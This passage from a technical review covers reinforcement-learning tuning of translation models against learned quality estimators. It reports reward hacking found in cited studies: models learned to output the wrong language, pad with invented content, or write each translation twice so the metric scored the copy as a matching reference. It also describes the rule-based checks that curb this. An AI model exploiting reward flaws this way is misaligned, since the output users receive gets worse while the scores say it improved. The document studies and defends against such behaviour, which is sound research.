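Selecting data gave the largest gain in BLEU, at 4.1 points for French. Tuning with COMET-QE added about another half a point and left BLEURT unchanged. Reranking raised COMET-QE far more than tuning did, by 25.6 points for French, but lowered BLEU by 5.6 points and BLEURT by 1.9. Picking the highest of 100 scores favours candidates that the estimator overrates, so this is closer to overoptimization than to the potential overfitting effect that Ramos and colleagues describe.

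Ramos and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that neural metrics make better rewards than BLEU. On the German data, tuning on BLEU raised COMET-QE slightly more than tuning on COMET-QE itself. On a smaller collection of talks, all three rewards had nearly the same effect. English–French BLEU rose from 41.47 to 44.58 with BLEU as the reward, 44.48 with COMET and 44.56 with COMET-QE, while BLEURT fell slightly in every case. This fits the suspicion of Choshen and colleagues that such gains may not come from the reward, but Ramos and colleagues report no run with shuffled rewards to test it. They also used only automatic evaluation.

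Tuning does save time when there are many sentences to translate. For 2,999 German test sentences, ordinary decoding took 5 minutes, reranking 183 and MBR 212. Tuning took 288 minutes but is done only once, so it takes less total time than reranking after about 5,000 sentences.

### Rising reward and falling quality in He et al.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, looked directly for overoptimization. They noted that the 800-translation experiment had been limited by its small dataset, and asked whether QE models trained on far more ratings could now serve as reward models. They tested 12 settings, combining three QE models, two translation models and two groups of languages. The QE models were COMET-QE-DA, trained on Direct Assessments; COMET-QE-MQM, further trained on MQM data; and UniTE-MUP. The translation models were Llama-2-7B, a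 general language model, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a dedicated translation model. The high-resource group paired English with Chinese and German, and the low-resource group paired Ukrainian with English and Czech.

He and colleagues first trained each translation model on sentence pairs, 2 million for the high-resource group and 200,000 for the other. They then tuned it with a method called RAFT, using only source sentences. For each sentence, the translation model samples eight translations, the QE model scores them, and the translation model trains on the highest-scoring one as if it were a reference. Unlike REINFORCE, RAFT never directly lowers the probability of a bad translation.

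With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, the estimated reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four settings. In two of them, BLEURT improved at first and then declined, and in the third it fell from the start. The other two QE models led to the same problem in most cases, though not in all. These were the BLEURT scores on the test sets, for the checkpoints that had done best on development data. The second figure in each pair is for RAFT+, which adds the researchers' remedy:

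| | Before tuning | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 / 70.3 | 70.5 / 70.9 | 69.4 / 70.1 |
| Llama-2, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 64.8 | 68.6 / 69.0 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 / 63.1 | 68.9 / 69.4 | 61.0 / 60.5 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 / 65.9 | 51.9 / 65.6 | 39.4 / 65.8 |

Plain RAFT still beat the starting model in eight of the 12 settings, so overoptimization often began only after a real improvement. A team with development data could stop training before the decline. All four losses occurred with NLLB, and three of them were severe.

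Reference-based COMET did not reflect some of the damage. When He and colleagues tuned NLLB on the low-resource languages with COMET-QE-DA, the average COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while BLEURT dropped by 18 points. For Czech–Ukrainian, COMET rose from 57.3 to 73.8 while chrF fell from 25.7 to 10.3. This is probably because COMET and COMET-QE have similar designs and overlapping training data.

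### Errors that the QE models rewarded

The main errors were translations of the wrong length or into the wrong language. In one Chinese–English example, a correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", received a reward of 2.84. A version followed by invented rules, such as never drinking alone, received 5.60. A German translation of the same phrase received 4.58.

Such errors were rare early in training and surged later. Selecting the highest-scoring translations for training can cause this. Suppose 1% of a model's translations have a certain fault, and the estimator always scores those translations highest. With eight candidates per sentence, the chance that at least one has the fault is 1 − 0.99⁸, so 7.7% of the selected training examples will have it. If the tuned model then produces the fault at that rate, it will appear in 47% of the next selection and 99% of the one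 after. The fault spreads more slowly in real training, because the estimator overrates only some faulty translations and one round of training does not change the model that much.

RAFT+ excludes these errors by rule. It sets the reward to minus infinity if a language detector finds the wrong language, or if the ratio of the translation's length to the source's falls outside the most common half of ratios in the training data. The length rule is strict, since about half of the original sentence pairs would fail it too.

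RAFT+ beat plain RAFT in 10 of the 12 settings and the starting model in 11. It lost to the starting model only with NLLB and UniTE-MUP on the high-resource languages, where He and colleagues suspect errors that neither rule detects. Invented content of a normal length in the right language would be an example.

Part of the gain may come from the rules instead of the estimator. NLLB's Chinese–English output initially had a chrF score of only 15.2, which suggests a serious fault, and COMET-QE-MQM with the rules raised this to 43.2. Training on candidates in the right language and of normal length might fix much of such output without any quality score. He and colleagues did not report a run that tested this by choosing at random among the candidates that passed both rules. Plain RAFT reached 35.5 in this case without the rules, so the estimator evidently contributed.

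The human evaluation avoids the weaknesses the metrics share. Professional translators compared Llama-2's translations before and after RAFT+ tuning. They judged the tuned translation at least as good in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. The evaluation did not cover the low-resource languages, where the metrics had disagreed most.

He and colleagues also stress how little data the tuning needed. Tuning on about 10,000 source sentences improved Llama-2 more on the low-resource languages than continued training on up to 3 million extra, poor-quality sentence pairs. The comparison doesn't count the ratings used to train the QE model, though these already existed and can be reused in many projects.

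### Comparison with the eBay estimator

The eBay estimator gave nearly the same score to everything, including titles with scrambled words. The newer QE models must be able to distinguish better from worse among ordinary translations, because tuning with them produced gains that professional translators confirmed. These models were trained on more ratings and also used pretrained encoders, so the experiments cannot show which mattered more.

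The eBay estimator slightly preferred untranslated English titles to real Spanish translations, and this fault survived almost unchanged in later work. Liu and colleagues report that a modern QE model gives a perfect score to a "translation" that repeats the source sentence. Systems competing at WMT presumably seldom leave whole sentences untranslated or write in the wrong language, so the pooled ratings contain few examples of how people rate such output, the same kind of gap as in the eBay log.

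More ratings of the usual kind would not be enough to make a QE model penalize translations into the wrong language. The model receives a source sentence x and a translation y, but not the language the user requested. If x is English and y is a good Korean translation, r̂(x,y) is the same whether the user wanted Korean or Chinese, but it should be high only for Korean. A pretrained encoder may make this problem worse than it was at eBay, because it gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages.

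Estimators trained on the larger collections therefore do not share the general insensitivity of the eBay estimator. Their faults instead appear on outputs that are rare before tuning, so the estimators are far more useful, but their faults are harder to find in advance.

### Translation models tuned on learned metrics in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers were applying these methods to large language models that reason before they translate. *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for translation, reports that one of them, MT-R1-Zero by Feng and colleagues, combines rules with a metric in its reward. *Translation with Thought* (2026) gives a reason for such combinations. When its developers tuned a model only on COMET or CometKiwi, BLEU fell rapidly because the model had learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source.

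To address this, they added BLEU to the reward. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, both scores then rose together, instead of one rising at the expense of the other. This is weak evidence of better translations, because the reward included both scores. Adding BLEU also brings back the need for reference translations and penalises correct translations that are worded differently from them.

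Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that adds together the rewards from several estimators. One of them, MetricX, gives the whole translation a single score without using a reference. Another, AutoMQM, marks individual errors, and a third marks passages that sound unnatural. These markings let training penalise particular words, much as the Heidelberg group had done with human error markings.

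Adding estimators' scores together protects against a fault only if the penalties for it outweigh any overrating. If MetricX overrates a faulty translation by 3 points and AutoMQM deducts 5, the sum still discourages the fault. If AutoMQM misses the error, the translation keeps the 3 extra points. Estimators trained on similar ratings are likely to miss some of the same errors.

Liu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University give the most extreme example of a single estimator failing. They tuned LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual language model, on text in 22 source languages, with MetricX as the only reward and no references. The share of translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. For translations from seven representative languages into the others, the average score on spBLEU, a multilingual version of BLEU, fell from 15.73 to 1.47. The training included a KL penalty, but its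 weight of 0.01 was evidently too small to prevent this.

A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, used a different exploit and wrote every translation twice. Larger models did not do this. MetricX can work with or without a reference and receives all its input as one text, so it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly. The flaw was in the input format, and a general test of agreement with human ratings would not have revealed it.

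The Carnegie Mellon reward adds two checks to MetricX. Language detectors give any translation in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25, after masking passages that mix languages. The other check is a word-alignment score, which pairs words in the source and the translation that have similar meanings. Precision is the share of translated words with a partner, recall is the share of source words with one, and the score combines them:

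F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 9 words of a 10-word source have partners. If the translation also has 10 words, precision and recall are both 0.9, and so is F1. If the model adds 10 invented words, precision falls to 0.45 and F1 to 0.6. The reward includes 20 times F1, so the padding lowers the reward by 6 points, which is large relative to MetricX's 25-point scale.

The results show what each check contributed:

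| Reward for LLaMAX3-8B | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The references averaged 62 tokens. The xCOMET scores give no credit to translations in the wrong language. With the language check alone, the model added content, which lowered spBLEU by more than 3 points, yet xCOMET rose by 5. xCOMET also scored this version slightly higher than the final one. The word-alignment check therefore corrected an error that xCOMET, a second learned metric, also failed to detect.

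Human judges compared the final model with the starting model on two language pairs. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the final model in 42% of cases and the starting model in 24%, and rated 34% as ties. For English–Kannada, they preferred the final model in 51% of cases and the starting model in 10%, and rated 39% as ties.

Reinforcement learning accounted for only part of the improvement. Liu and colleagues also had the original model produce 32 translations per sentence, selected the best with the same combined reward, and trained on those in the ordinary way. This raised average spBLEU from 17.27 to 18.82, which was 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning, which reached 19.49.

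As in the 800-translation experiment, the researchers used references to choose their settings. They picked the weight of 20 by comparing spBLEU scores on a validation set, and they trained only on language pairs in which the model initially scored between 1 and 20. Training without that selection of pairs lowered the score by less than half a point. The weight mattered more, since raising it from 20 to 25 lowered average spBLEU on the validation set from 19.71 to 16.66. A team without references could therefore easily choose a poor weight.

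### Metrics that have shaped the output they score

Pombal and colleagues use the term "metric interference" for the evaluation problem that arises when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system's output and to measure its quality. They studied it in data selection and MBR decoding, not in reinforcement learning. In the 2024 WMT competition, a system that used COMET for MBR decoding ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation.

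In their English–Chinese experiments, choosing among 20 candidates with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21 and BLEURT from 72.89 to 72.55. The MetricX score improved. For about a third of the sentences, COMET and chrF gave conflicting results on whether the translation had improved. Data selection caused less distortion, perhaps because the metric affects the output only through what the model learns.

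The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric from the one used for tuning, but Pombal et al. found this inadequate if the two metrics are related. Choosing translations by BLEURT score also distorted their COMET scores, though less than choosing them by COMET score did. Most neural metrics share training data and have similar designs, so they can all give high scores to a translation that people dislike. He et al. had already seen this problem when COMET scores did not reflect the damage from tuning on COMET-QE.

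Pombal and colleagues propose an alternative that estimates the score COMET would have given without interference. They train a random forest to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations from a system that did not optimise COMET. The forest then predicts a corrected COMET score for the affected system. The correction barely improved agreement with human rankings, from 0.8277 to 0.8278 across all systems and from 0.678 to 0.685 among the best ones. Using only reference-based metrics as inputs and training on more systems raised the overall figure to 0.866. These gains come from a single affected system, and they leave tuning on preferences to future work.

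Other researchers have responded by separating the two roles more strictly. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one version of CometKiwi only to choose among translations. For evaluation, it uses BLEU, chrF++, MetricX, xCOMET and Tan and Monz's ReMedy, all with references, and adds human judgements for English–Japanese. BLEU and chrF++, which measure overlap with the reference, agree less with people but are useful here because their errors are less likely to match CometKiwi's. The human judgements are a stronger safeguard, but like He and colleagues' human evaluation, they cover only a small share of the languages tested.

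### Smaller rating sets for less common languages

Pooled ratings are unevenly distributed across languages. The 2024 WMT evaluation covered 11 language pairs, which included Hindi and Icelandic but not Swahili or Kannada. Liu and colleagues tested their model in 1,414 translation directions, and for most of these MetricX presumably relied on training ratings from other languages. A small set of ratings for those directions could still help.

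*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the quality estimation (QE) model instead of the translation model, with initial experiments on English–Malayalam. The QE model, a language model with 3 or 4 billion parameters, produces a quality score and an explanation of the errors. Its reward depends on how well both match their targets. Rewarding the correct error category as well as the score worked better than rewarding the score alone, so each rated translation provided more information. The target explanations are synthetic, and the QE model can learn their mistakes.

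The synthetic explanations supplement scarce human ratings, much as the auxiliary data did in 2018. A good correlation with held-back ratings would not show how few ratings a QE model needs before a translation system can safely train against it. According to Liu and colleagues, MetricX agreed best with human ratings among the metrics in the 2024 WMT comparison, yet tuning on it alone still produced output in the wrong language nine times out of ten.
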